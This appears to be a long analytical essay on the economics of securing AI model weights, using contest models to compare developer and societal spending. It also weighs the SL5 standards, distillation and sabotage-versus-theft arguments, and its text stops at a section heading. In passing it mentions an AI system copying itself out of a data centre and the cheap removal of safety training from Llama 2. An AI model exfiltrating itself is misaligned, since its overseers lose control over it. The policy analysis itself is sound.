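| θa | Developer spends, as a share of n | Chance of no theft | Society would spend, as a share of n | Chance of no theft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 5% | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 4% | 40% | 25% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 25% |

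As long as θa is at most λ/2 (0.1 here), the developer's own interest is enough to make it deter the thief. Society would not want it to spend more, however much harm a theft would do to others, because no theft takes place.

When θa is between λ/2 and Λ/2, society would spend enough to deter the thief, but the developer would not. As θa rises past 0.1, the developer starts to spend less, while the amount society would spend keeps growing. Society would spend about six times as much as the developer at 0.25, and 25 times as much at 0.5. Leaving aside for now whether governments should intervene, this is the range in which they could turn likely theft into no theft.

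Above Λ/2, neither society nor the developer would pay for full deterrence, but society would still spend (Λ/λ)² times as much as the developer, which here is 25 times. The ratio is squared because the chance of safety rises only with the square root of spending. Society wants that chance to be five times as high as the developer does, so it must spend 25 times as much.

If Λ is well above 1, the formula can give a guarding budget larger than the model's worth. With Λ at 3 and θa at 1.2, society would spend 120 to guard a model worth 100. The formula assumes that the model already exists and calculates only how much to spend on guarding it. If guarding a model safely costs more than its total worth, including the benefits to customers, society would be better off without it.

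The algebra behind the two branches comes from earlier work on contests. Linster (1993), in *Stackelberg Rent-Seeking*, analysed contests in which one side moves first and the two sides may value the prize differently. Brookins, Matros and Tzachrista, in *Sequential Contests with Incomplete Information*, give the solution for a prize worth v₁ to the first mover and v₂ to the second. If v₂ is at most half of v₁, the first mover spends v₂ and deters the other side. Otherwise it spends v₁²/(4v₂). Setting v₁ = λn and v₂ = θan gives the developer's two branches. In the example above, v₁ is 20 and v₂ is 50, so the first mover spends 400/200 = 2, as before.

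### What the result depends on

The model assumes that both sides are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average outcomes. A risk-neutral developer considers a certain loss of 20 and a one-in-five chance of losing 100 equally bad. A company that one theft could ruin would probably consider the gamble worse, and a government might feel the same way about a small chance of a disaster. Raising λ or Λ can account for this dislike of risk, but only crudely.

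The model also includes only one thief, although developers face several. Hausken and Bier (2011), in *Defending against multiple different attackers*, find that a strong attacker can drive the others away by taking so much of the asset that they lose interest in what remains. The defender can then concentrate on the strong attacker. Copying undermines this mechanism because the first thief leaves the file in place. Later thieves can still copy it, though their copies may be worth less to them once others have the same model.

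If extra thieves don't get in each other's way, they make things worse for the developer. A developer with a 90% chance of stopping each of five independent thieves has only a 59% chance of stopping them all. Extra thieves are less of a problem for deterrence, because the same guarding applies to all of them. Guarding that is enough to deter the thief with the highest θa also deters the others at no extra cost.

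The model also assumes that the thief weighs gain against cost in money, which is harder to defend. An intelligence agency under orders to get the weights may hardly care what the operation costs. In the formulas, the parameter a then becomes very large, and the developer's best response is to spend almost nothing. For example, if the weights are worth ten times as much to the thief as to the developer, with n at 100, λ at 0.2 and θ at 0.5, the developer spends 0.2 and almost certainly loses them.

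That advice depends on the assumption that the thief can always spend more. Suppose instead that the same thief has a budget of 10 and is willing to use all of it. The developer then does best to spend 5, which is 25 times as much as before, and has an even chance of avoiding theft. The number of skilled people a state can assign to the theft may therefore matter more than how badly it wants the weights.

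The developer must also know what the weights are worth to the thief. Brookins and colleagues calculate how much a first mover should spend when it knows only the range of possible values. In their example, the second mover's value is equally likely to be anything from 100 to 900. A first mover with 200 at stake spends 25, compared with 20 if it knew that the other side's value was exactly 500. With 800 at stake, it spends 225 instead of 320. Spending 225 deters rivals whose value is below 225, about one in six, and the rest attack. Uncertainty therefore removes the sharp division between full deterrence and tolerated predation, and a developer that knows little about its enemies should expect to deter some and not others.

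Finally, the formulas assume that both sides calculate well. When Brookins and colleagues ran these contests in a laboratory, first movers spent about half of the value they had at stake on average, whatever amount was optimal in theory. Second movers often dropped out, matched the first mover's spending or slightly exceeded it. Spending half of the value at stake is optimal for a developer only when θa is exactly λ/2. In the example where the developer would lose 20 from a theft and the optimal spending is 2, spending half would mean spending 10. Against a thief who responds as the theory predicts, this would raise the chance of avoiding theft from 20% to about 45% but leave the developer about 3 units worse off on average.

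## The case for spending until theft does not pay

In the adapted model, society may want full deterrence even when the developer would rather accept a likely theft. Several researchers think the strongest AI models are in this position or soon will be. They write about SL5, the top of RAND's scale, rather than θ, but they want much the same thing, which is defences so good that even the most capable states would probably fail to get the weights.

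### What a theft would cost

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this case forcefully in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay about the race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence. A finished model is a file, so a rival who copies it matches years of work and a huge investment at once, and nobody can get the copy back. RAND (2024) counts one or two cases where this has already happened to a model that was then among the best in the world. The models, from Meta and Mistral, were leaked rather than taken in break-ins.

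Aschenbrenner most fears the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself. He did not think it mattered much if someone stole GPT-4. A country that stole a model capable of AI research could use it to build better models, even if the country had been far behind the day before. The thief's gain usually shrinks as a model ages and gets cheaper to reproduce, but it doesn't have to shrink if the stolen model can improve its successors.

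If its weights were stolen, the leading developer would lose its head start, and with it the time to be careful. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making very powerful AI safe, but a lead of one or two months would leave none. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks AI companies' safety practices, likewise argues that a developer can't give safety much priority if rivals can immediately steal the models that speed up its research. The argument is about models that help a company as much as if its staff worked ten times faster. The blog's guess is that such models would make AI progress about three times faster overall.

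In the model's terms, this adds a lot to Λ, society's loss, and may also raise λ, the developer's own loss. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, expect that once AI can automate most AI research, a leading model will be worth more for the research it does inside the company than for what customers pay. A developer can still sell access after a theft, but it loses its lead over the thief.

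Thieves may also be less careful than the developers they steal from. Ladish (2024) observes in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that most plans for getting useful work out of AI that may not share its makers' goals need a cautious developer. Someone under enough pressure to steal a model probably won't follow such a plan. Safety training wouldn't stop them either. Ladish's group removed it from Llama 2, which Meta had released openly, for a few hundred dollars.

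Strong security would still matter even if China has already caught up and there is no lead to lose, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, argued in a May 2025 talk (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). Closely matched rivals have more reason to sabotage each other, and a developer that loses a few weeks at the wrong moment may never recover. Many of the same defences would also help to contain an AI system that tried to copy itself out of the data centre. The adapted model leaves out both benefits, so it understates the value of this kind of guarding.

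These arguments strongly support protecting a model that can automate research, but they apply much less strongly to one that is only slightly better than models anyone can download.

### Why the work has to start early

RAND thought in 2024 that developers could take most of the urgent steps within about a year. These included keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, letting fewer people use them and hiring outside experts to attack the defences. But the measures needed to stop the most capable states might take around five years to develop and deploy, or until about 2029.

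The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, is aiming for 2028 or 2029. Its technical group has about a hundred members, including security engineers from the leading AI companies. The draft standard it published in March 2026 covers only the slowest parts of the job, such as secure buildings, new chip features and programmes for vetting staff. Chipmakers need years to add a security feature, and customers have little influence once the design is settled.

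The task force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but doesn't want them to operate at SL5 yet. Nevo similarly argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that developing the tools does not by itself slow AI down, since nobody has to use them until a model becomes important enough.

A simple example shows why an option like this can be worth buying. Suppose that preparing for SL5 costs 10 and switching it on costs another 40. If the model turns out to be dangerous, a thief will certainly get it unless SL5 is on, and the theft will do harm worth 100. If the model is not dangerous, a theft does no harm. A developer that waits for proof of danger before preparing will be too late to switch SL5 on. If there is a one-in-four chance that the model will be dangerous, the expected cost is 10 + 40/4 = 20 with preparation and 100/4 = 25 without it. Preparing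 is the better choice whenever the chance is above one in six.

Even the task force's schedule may be too slow. Its draft standard cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, published by the task force's non-profit host, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), predicts that on the default path SL5 will probably arrive after automated AI research. Thiergart said in 2025 that the effort was already about three years late. Aschenbrenner describes the resulting choice between pressing ahead and letting China take the model, or waiting for the security work to finish and risking the lead anyway.

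The companies' own plans stop short of SL5. AI Lab Watch found that their published policies provided for only SL3 or SL4, even for very powerful models. The exception was Anthropic's promise to protect against states eventually, which AI Lab Watch doubted. Each policy let the company lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without them. AI Lab Watch wants companies to state what security they would think appropriate if they had no competitors, and to admit when they fall short of it.

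It does give one reason to delay some of the work. AI will probably speed up some security tasks before SL5 is needed, so companies might leave those for later and start with the ones AI can't speed up, which presumably include pouring concrete.

### What SL4 and SL5 require

RAND's benchmarks for the two levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL5 must also do everything on the SL4 list. The main differences are these:

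| | SL4 | SL5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | Weights sit on separate machines with a few controlled connections | Weights sit on a completely isolated network, except when serving customers |
| Data going out | Hardware caps the total, at perhaps 5% of the weights' size a year | Very strict rules stop even approved staff from taking out large amounts |
| Hardware and software | Experts audit all hardware, and only approved programs run | Everything comes from the developer itself or an extremely reliable supplier |
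| People | Staff with direct access go through checks like those for US nuclear weapons personnel | Everyone who enters is under supervision |
| Independent layers of defence | Four | Eight |

Some of these measures, such as hiring more people to watch the same network, only add to h, the amount of guarding. Others, such as rebuilding the network so that an attacker gets less for the same effort, also lower θ, the effectiveness of attack.

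The cap on outgoing data is the clearest case of a lower θ. If the cap lets out 5% of the weights a year, stealing a complete copy over the network would take 20 years. Hiring another thousand hackers would not speed up the theft unless they found a way to compress the file or get around the cap. To make the cap harder to get around, RAND recommends that developers remove wireless parts, block USB ports and keep phones and laptops away from the machines.

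The cap also restricts honest use. For a two-terabyte model, a cap of 5% a year allows about 25 kilobits a second, or roughly 500 words of plain text a second shared among everyone using that copy. This might be enough for a research team but not for a popular chatbot. RAND's experts disagreed about such caps. Some considered them very useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would severely harm legitimate use without stopping thieves. Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact limit to each developer and suggest ways to work within it, such as deleting a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the secure area.

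Reducing the number of people with access can lower θ at little direct cost. Suppose that a foreign agency has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of recruiting any particular employee. If a thousand employees can reach the weights, the agency has a 63% chance of recruiting at least one of them. If only thirty can, its chance is 3%. Requiring two people to approve each sensitive action lowers θ further. Some of RAND's experts insisted on limiting access to a number of people in the low tens, and others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable.

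Independent layers are a powerful way to lower θ because their effects multiply. RAND counts a layer as independent only if it should hold even after every other layer has failed. If an attacker has an even chance of getting through each layer, four layers let through one attack in 16, and eight let through one in 256. In the contest function, with θ and the attacker's spending fixed, the same improvement would take 17 times as much spending on guarding. If eight layers cost twice as much as four, doubling the layers has therefore cut θ by a factor of 8.5.

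Real layers are rarely so independent, since one corrupt administrator may be able to switch off several. A developer also has to defend every route to the weights. Nevo's list of attacks has nine categories, from stolen passwords to armed break-ins. If a developer stops 99% of attempts in each category and faces one attempt from each, it has a 91% chance of stopping all nine. RAND warns that spending more against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere.

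Under the task force's draft standard, a developer would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, "weight enclaves" would hold the weights and run only code that the developer has tested and signed. Engineers could not write and run code interactively there. Each enclave would occupy a single building, and any transfer above the data limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Two people with the highest internal clearance would have to be present in the secure areas at all times.

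Such a design would disrupt how companies now train models, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training one model across several distant sites might become infeasible. They also want chips that decrypt the weights only inside the chip, so that an attacker who controls the rest of the computer cannot read them. Current chips fall short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, still rely on the computer's main processor for some of this protection, and commercial chips are not designed to resist physical attacks.

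### Can defence be made cheap enough?

In the model, society should pay for full deterrence only if θa is at most Λ/2. The case for SL5 therefore depends on finding designs that lower θ enough. The next table shows the cost of guarding plus average losses from theft when each party chooses the amount of guarding that is best for itself, using the adapted model with n = 100, Λ = 1 and λ = 0.2.

| θa | Total cost to society | Total cost to the developer |
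| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 87.5 | 19.5 |
| 1 | 75 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 16.7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |

A redesign that lowered θa from 2 to 0.3 would be worth 57.5 to society but less than 3 to the developer. The developer has little reason to pay for it, because the developer would still accept a likely theft after the redesign. If θa stays at 2, deterring theft is not worthwhile even for society, because it would cost 200 to protect a model worth 100. So the case for SL5 is mostly for research and construction, and only then for a larger guarding budget.

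Nobody has shown that such a design works. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that protecting a model connected to the internet from the strongest states was not feasible. Its experts disagreed more about SL4 and SL5 than about the lower levels. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop anyone, which would make θ very low. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's best operation, which would make θ very high.

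The task force leaves large gaps in its draft. It doesn't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and it admits that existing tools can't reliably catch training data that a skilled attacker has doctored. Aschenbrenner quotes a security expert who estimates that even an all-out private effort would probably fail if stealing the weights were China's top priority, and that cutting China's chance of success below 10% would more or less require a government project.

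SL5 may also require a developer to stop selling access to the model. The draft standard covers training and internal use, and Thiergart has asked whether a company operating at SL5 could serve customers at all. Lost sales add to h, though they would matter less for a model used mainly for research inside the company.

Security measures can also slow research. Aschenbrenner would accept a 10% slowdown in American research, because keeping a lead at 90% of the speed is better than having the whole lead stolen. His comparison assumes that theft is certain without the measures and impossible with them. If the value of a lead is proportional to the leader's speed, a small increase in the chance of keeping it justifies a 10% slowdown, such as from 45% to anything above 50%. But a lead also depends on how fast the rival moves. If the leader progresses at 100 and the rival at 80, slowing to 90 halves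 the rate at which the gap grows. The chance of keeping the lead would then have to double to make up for the slowdown.

A further difficulty is that Aschenbrenner expects intelligence agencies to "pay any cost" once they understand what is at stake. Guarding can't make theft unprofitable for such a thief, but SL5 could still make the theft fail, since even a state's resources are limited. If the thief will spend a fixed budget whatever happens, the contest function implies that a developer must spend 9θ times that budget for a 90% chance of stopping the theft. That is nine times the thief's budget when θ is 1, and 0.9 times when θ is 0.1. A low θ is therefore even more important against a determined state than against a thief who is looking for a profit.

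### If the thief takes something else

A thief who can't get the weights might steal the methods used to train them. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (July 2026) find that methods are much harder to protect than weights. Methods exist in code, documents and people's heads, and an important one may fit into a short conversation. A cap on outgoing data can't stop someone from sending a few lines of code. Methods are also valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

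Aschenbrenner agrees and would protect methods first. He thinks the leading companies' secrets could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. In 2024 he warned that crucial secrets would leak to China within one or two years. That time has passed, but outsiders can hardly check whether he was right. He nevertheless considers the secrets defensible, because perhaps only dozens of people need to know the details of any one breakthrough, and some trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour.

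At the highest level, though, protecting methods would intrude on people's lives far more than securing a file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list on-site living quarters, travel restrictions and a ban on remote work. Thiergart doubts that AI companies could separate their teams as strictly as secret government programmes do without a prohibitive loss of productivity.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, requires no break-in. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models came close to leading American ones on several tests with reportedly about a tenth of the computing power or less. They attribute this partly to better methods, including distillation from reasoning models. This is evidence that distillation works, but it doesn't establish that DeepSeek copied an American model or how much it gained by distilling.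 The work also cost more than it first appeared to. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and outside analysts put its hardware spending at well over $500 million.

That spending also helps answer the objection. Stolen methods are useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply them, but anyone who can run the model can use stolen weights immediately. Protecting the weights would still keep a dangerous model away from most criminals and small states. It would do less to hold back China, the thief that Aschenbrenner worries about most, because Chinese developers are among those best able to use the other routes.

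Distillation also requires access to a model's answers, so the draft SL5 standard protects answers as well as weights. Outsiders have nothing to train on if a model never leaves an isolated network. But selling access to a model means giving customers its answers, so SL5 protection for its weights would still leave distillation open.

Suppose, in the adapted model, that distillation is nearly free and gives a thief 60% of the benefit of having the weights, while doing 60% of the harm. Stealing the weights then adds only the other 40% of each. With θ at 0.4, and with a and Λ both at 1 before accounting for distillation, the cost of deterring weight theft falls from 40 to 16. Deterrence is still worthwhile because the thief's extra gain and the extra harm have shrunk by the same proportion, but it now prevents only 40% as much harm. If the developer later found a way to block distillation,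 the weights would become more attractive to steal and the cost of deterrence would return to 40.

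## The case for living with some theft

SL5 would be expensive, and a rival could still get much of a model's ability through distillation or stolen methods. Some people conclude that developers should keep out criminals and terrorists but accept that the strongest states may get in. One argument for this view is that strict security uses up research time that would be worth more elsewhere. Another is that a state that can't steal its rival's best model may try to destroy it instead.

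### Growing first and guarding later

In the one-period model, an owner may knowingly guard too little to stop every attack. In *Predation and Accumulation*, Grossman and Kim study this choice over many generations of two families, one a potential predator and the other its prey. Each generation inherits some wealth and divides it among consumption, productive capital, and either weapons or fortifications. Predation moves wealth from the prey to the predator and can destroy some of it.

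In Grossman and Kim's model, the prey tolerates predation while the predator is much poorer. As the predator gradually catches up over the generations, the prey's property becomes less safe and its capital grows more slowly. Eventually the prey's property is so insecure that one generation does better by building enough fortifications to deter the predator. That generation's property is perfectly safe, but it accumulates capital more slowly than the earlier generations that tolerated theft.

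A small example follows the same course, using the 1995 formulas with a limit on what the attacker can spend instead of the growth paper's algebra. In this example, θ is 0.4, fighting destroys nothing, and whatever each family has left doubles before the next generation inherits it. Each generation of prey considers only how much it will have left.

| Generation | Prey's wealth | Predator's wealth | Prey spends on guarding | Share the prey keeps | Growth in the prey's wealth |
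| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 6 | 94% | 76% |
| 2 | 176 | 13 | 25 | 83% | 38% |
| 3 | 242 | 60 | 97 | 100% | 20% |

The first generation could deter the predator for 40, but tolerating some theft costs only 12, including both guarding and losses. For the second generation, deterrence would cost 70 and tolerance costs 55. By the third, the predator can mount such a heavy attack that deterrence costs less than tolerance.

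If the prey had deterred the predator from the start, its wealth would have grown by 20% a generation and reached 173 after three generations. If it tolerates theft for the first two, its wealth reaches 290. But the predator ends up with 119 instead of 8, which is 41% of the prey's wealth instead of less than 5%. Tolerating theft is therefore a good choice only if the family cares about its own wealth and not about staying ahead.

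This account only partly fits AI. A criminal gang is poor next to a leading developer, but a major state is not, so a developer worried about China may already be in the position of the third generation. Copying also changes the outcome. In the adapted model, a developer that loses only a fifth of its AI model's value in a theft (λ = 0.2) pays for deterrence only if θa is 0.1 or less. If θa is 0.4, it keeps tolerating theft however rich the thief becomes, unless someone else makes it switch to deterrence.

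In Grossman and Kim's model, prey can also build fortifications in the same generation that they decide to have them. AI developers can't fortify that quickly if RAND's five-year estimate is right, so even those who want to tolerate theft for now have a reason to start preparing.

### Stolen models lose value

A stolen model loses value as better ones appear, unlike seized farmland, which is still worth having years later. Suppose the model's value halves every six months, the rate implied by Ord's estimate that the cost of reproducing a model falls by a factor of four each year. A thief needs time to find chips and set up the software to run the model. If this takes three months, the thief's gain falls to 2^(−3/6), or about 71%, of what it would have been on the day of the theft.

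The next table shows how ageing changes the cost of full deterrence, θan, if n is 100, θ is 0.4 and a starts at 1.

| Months before the thief can use the model | Thief's gain compared with immediate use | Cost of full deterrence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 40 |
| 3 | 71% | 28 |
| 6 | 50% | 20 |
| 12 | 25% | 10 |

Anything that delays the thief is therefore a defence, even if the theft eventually succeeds. Limits on chip exports, for instance, could cause such a delay.

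The ageing of model weights is a good reason to spend less on security, but not to tolerate theft. As with distillation, if the harm to society shrinks in proportion to the thief's gain, full deterrence is still worthwhile wherever it was before. The result changes only if the harm shrinks faster than the gain.

Ageing is more useful for deciding which models to guard. After two years, a model is worth a sixteenth of its original value, and deterring its theft costs 2.5 instead of 40. A developer could keep its strictest rules for the newest model and relax them for the others.

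But some of the harm from a theft would last much longer. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that recent discoveries by AI companies threaten cryptographic systems. According to Faisal, the agency also says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can. A thief whose stolen model could repeat such a discovery might be able to read years of old messages, and the release of a better model six months later would not make them secret again. ynet noted that US officials do not regard the threat as immediate or widespread.

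A model that can do AI research is a more important exception. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers. The first country to achieve this might pull far ahead of rivals who had been only months behind. The paper quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has discussed fitting a decade of research into a year or a month.

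Suppose that automated research goes ten times as fast as research does now. In the three months the thief needs to get the stolen model running, the field would then make thirty months of progress at today's pace. If a model's commercial value halves with every six months of such progress, the stolen copy would by then be worth only about 3% of its original value.

But a thief with enough chips can use the copy to develop its successor. If the thief's research is then as fast as the owner's, the thief stays three months behind. Without the theft, it would have fallen behind by another nine months of ordinary progress every month, so the gain from stealing keeps growing. The ageing argument therefore holds for most of today's stolen models, but not when the thief has plenty of chips and the model can automate research.

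### What strict security costs in research

Brianna Rosen told the *Financial Times* that measures such as isolated networks, narrower staff access and tighter control of suppliers could slow the development of models, as Mehta reported. "We have been warning about this for years," she told the newspaper, according to Faisal, and she still wants the industry to strengthen its defences urgently.

Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at OpenAI, explains in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* how security measures cause delay. Restricting access to the weights will make it harder for some employees to contribute. Dividing research into compartments means fewer people look at each problem. Employees already complain about having to use a company phone, and they would dislike a ban on bringing electronics to the office even more. Brundage considers these problems more important than the direct spending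 on staff and equipment.

When he wrote the essay, Brundage thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main kind of language model. If a company has a three-month lead and its rival keeps progressing at the company's original speed, a 10% slowdown from security measures uses up the lead in thirty months, and a 50% slowdown does so in six. Brundage gives 50% as an example of a slowdown that a company could not bear, but adds that most measures on their own would slow it far less. If the rival that overtakes it has weaker security, a thief can steal from the rival instead.

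A company may also suffer no harm from a theft. Brundage points out that if the public never finds out, the theft could damage national security without hurting the company's reputation. In the adapted model, this means a low λ, so the company has little reason to accept even a 10% slowdown.

Some of the usual methods for protecting government secrets might do more damage than a theft. American AI companies depend on many researchers who are not citizens, so Brundage considers it unworkable to require a security clearance for everyone. Such a rule could cause the companies to lose the lead it was meant to protect.

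Brundage half-jokingly uses the term "security doomer" for someone who thinks that states will always get in, or that keeping them out would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He finds the view reasonable, since attackers need to succeed only once and can have large budgets. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme reportedly cost around a billion dollars. But he thinks doomers are asking for too much protection. He would give up on keeping most research ideas secret and concentrate on the weights, a huge file that hardly anyone needs to access directly, even among the researchers who use the model every day. A developer can let staff query the model while making the file very hard to move.

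Brundage compares this with the private keys that certify secure websites. Some of these keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, and billions of people rely on them, yet their owners routinely keep them safe. The comparison is encouraging but somewhat optimistic, because a key is tiny and can stay inside one small device. A developer has to load a large model's weights onto many chips and keep them there while customers use the model. Brundage accepts that the chip features needed to protect weights in use were not yet ready for the largest models, and he wants much more testing before anyone relies on them.

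His other comparison is with nuclear weapons, which are so well protected that a would-be thief would do better to build one. That level of protection is a useful target for AI too. A thief who could train an equivalent model for 30 would not pay more than 30 to steal one, even if the model were worth 100 to them. With θ at 0.4, full deterrence would then cost 12 instead of 40. The saving disappears if the thief could not build the model at any price.

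Brundage imagines developers adjusting the balance between security and convenience according to how sensitive each model is, rather than giving every model this level of protection. That answers much of the objection that security slows work down, because a slowdown that would be ruinous across a whole company may be tolerable for one model. This is a weaker answer if the most sensitive model is also the one all the researchers use.

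### What a rival might do instead

A government that expects a rival to gain overwhelming power from AI has options besides theft. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will sabotage any AI project that comes close to giving a rival dominance. Their subject is superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state whose rival had such a system would have to fear that the rival would use it or lose control of it.

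They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Deterrence in MAIM means discouraging a dangerous AI project by threatening to wreck it, not by making theft unprofitable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an escalating series of methods, from cyberattacks and tampering with a model to destroying data centres or chip factories. States have used similar methods before, as in the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's.

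Hendrycks and colleagues place stealing a model's weights on the same rung of their escalation ladder as covert sabotage. A state can use either to stop a rival from pulling away, since theft helps it catch up and sabotage slows the rival. If a developer makes theft much harder, a frightened state may move to sabotage or to a higher rung. Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar point about countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, which might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

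An invented example shows how better security could backfire. Suppose a rival state would lose 100 if the leading state became dominant. It loses 5 by attempting theft, and success removes the danger. It loses 40 by attempting sabotage, mostly because of the risk of retaliation, and sabotage removes the danger four times in five. The expected loss from sabotage is therefore 40 plus a one-in-five chance of losing 100, or 60 in total. Theft is the better choice as long as it works more than 45% of the time, so security that pushes its success rate below that could lead the rival to choose sabotage instead.

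Suppose also that the leader loses 50 from a successful theft and 70 from sabotage. If better security cuts the chance of a successful theft from 50% to 40%, the rival switches to sabotage, and the leader's expected loss rises from 25 to 70. Much better security would prevent this. If theft worked only 3% of the time and sabotage only 30%, the rival would expect to lose more by trying either than the 100 it would lose by doing nothing, so the leader would be safe unless the rival was prepared to go to war.

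The example assumes that the rival chooses one or the other. A real intelligence agency could do both, and an intruder with enough network access to copy a model may also be able to damage it. Leaving weights easier to steal would keep the peace only if theft satisfied the thief. It would not satisfy a state that lacked the chips to run the model, or one that feared the leader would lose control of its own AI.

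### What the strategy recommends for weights

Hendrycks and colleagues want weights secured well enough to stop terrorists, but consider it implausible that companies could keep out a superpower. They think trying to do so would make companies less competitive and lose them talent. They recommend the middle one of the information security levels they compare. Their arguments are mostly about feasibility and the harm to companies. The idea that a rival's ability to steal makes sabotage less likely is an inference from their theory.

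Security that keeps out terrorists and criminals but not superpowers corresponds roughly to SL3 on RAND's scale, a level OpenAI and Anthropic may already be close to reaching. But Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, so following the recommendation would still require most of them to improve.

Tolerating theft by states also makes it harder to keep weights from terrorists, because the state that steals a model has to guard its own copy. If the original developer and the thief each have an independent 10% chance of losing their copy to criminals in a given year, the chance that at least one of them loses it is 19%. It would be higher if the thief were more careless than the developer or passed the model on to an ally.

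Hendrycks and colleagues are more worried about hardening AI projects against sabotage, which they compare to missile defence. A country that could shoot down incoming missiles would have less to fear from starting a war, so its rivals might feel threatened by a purely defensive system. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly advise states to avoid any hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

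Security against theft only partly overlaps with hardening. A cap on outgoing data makes a model harder to steal but does almost nothing to protect the building from a missile or its power supply from hackers. Isolated networks, vetted staff and armed guards protect against both thieves and saboteurs. A developer that took MAIM seriously could therefore put the cap first, although sabotage would then be the easier option for its rival.

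### Would states really turn to sabotage?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that states would behave as the theory predicts. They think China could very likely steal a leading American model if it wanted to, and that this could keep it competitive even if its own industry fell behind. For this reason, they doubt that any country will become dominant. Their point also supports the argument for tolerating theft, because a state that expects to keep up has less reason to attack. One commenter on their article called theft "arguably a type of maiming attack" because it narrows the gap between the two sides.

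Wildeford and Delaney's main objection is that threats of sabotage may not be believable. The nuclear policy that the United States published in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China's leaders could decide that they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States hardens its AI projects, conceals their progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack on them. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a standoff in which neither side knows what will provoke the other.

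The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) questions whether sabotage would achieve enough. The institute wants countries to stop the development of superintelligence well before anyone gets close to it. The essay points out that developers who discover tampering can return to an earlier saved version of the model. Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In war games the essay describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects in secret, which slowed both sides without stopping either.

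A delay seems a weak deterrent to a state that hopes to dominate the world. MIRI therefore expects threats to spread to targets unrelated to AI, which would increase the danger of escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a delay is useful. The racing state would have to spend on protection instead of research, and if it refused to negotiate, its rivals would understand its intentions better.

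These objections do not settle how much to spend on guarding weights. If sabotage is a poor substitute for theft, a state that can no longer steal may give up, or it may decide that only open war would work. The argument for tolerating theft is strongest if leaders would choose war, and nobody has much evidence about whether they would.

### Easy theft and the motive to race

Theft might also affect whether countries race. A forum post, *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, argues that better security makes winning the race more valuable and losing it worse, since the loser can't catch up by stealing the winner's model. The post calls this effect plausible but does not claim it is likely.

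Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose the view that countries should race, and they represent that view with a simple set of payoffs for two sides. Only the order of the numbers matters. The middle column of the next table shows their payoffs, which don't account for theft. The right-hand column shows an invented variation in which a side that stays out of the race can steal the result.

| What happens | One side's payoff without theft | Its payoff if theft is easy |
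| --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2.5 |
| Only the other side races | 0 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |

Without theft, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 2. If theft is easy, each does better by holding back and gets 3, so securing the weights would make both sides worse off.

Recent experience doesn't fit this argument neatly. *Hot Take*, another forum post with a similar argument, points out a puzzle: if governments can steal the best models, investors should be unwilling to pay for them, but OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. A low λ would explain this. If a developer loses only a fifth of a model's value to theft, investors keep the other four fifths even when theft is certain. Companies would then race about as hard with weak security as with strong. Security might affect governments'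 efforts more, since a military advantage is worth much less once a rival shares it. The post also acknowledges that the case for security is much stronger for anyone worried mainly about misuse.

### What the rival can see

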